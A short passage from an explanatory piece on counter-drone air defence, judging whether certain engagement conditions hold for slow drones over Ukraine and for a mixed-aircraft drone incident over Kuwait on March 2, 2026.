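Propeller drones over Ukraine come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because they are slow and no airliners fly there. The main difficulty is keeping track of Ukraine's own fighters and interceptor drones. The second condition would probably have failed over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, when Iranian drones, American F-15Es and a Kuwaiti fighter were in the same sky. Commanders would have had to move the friendly jets out of the area first, or keep approving targets one at a time and accept that more drones might get through.
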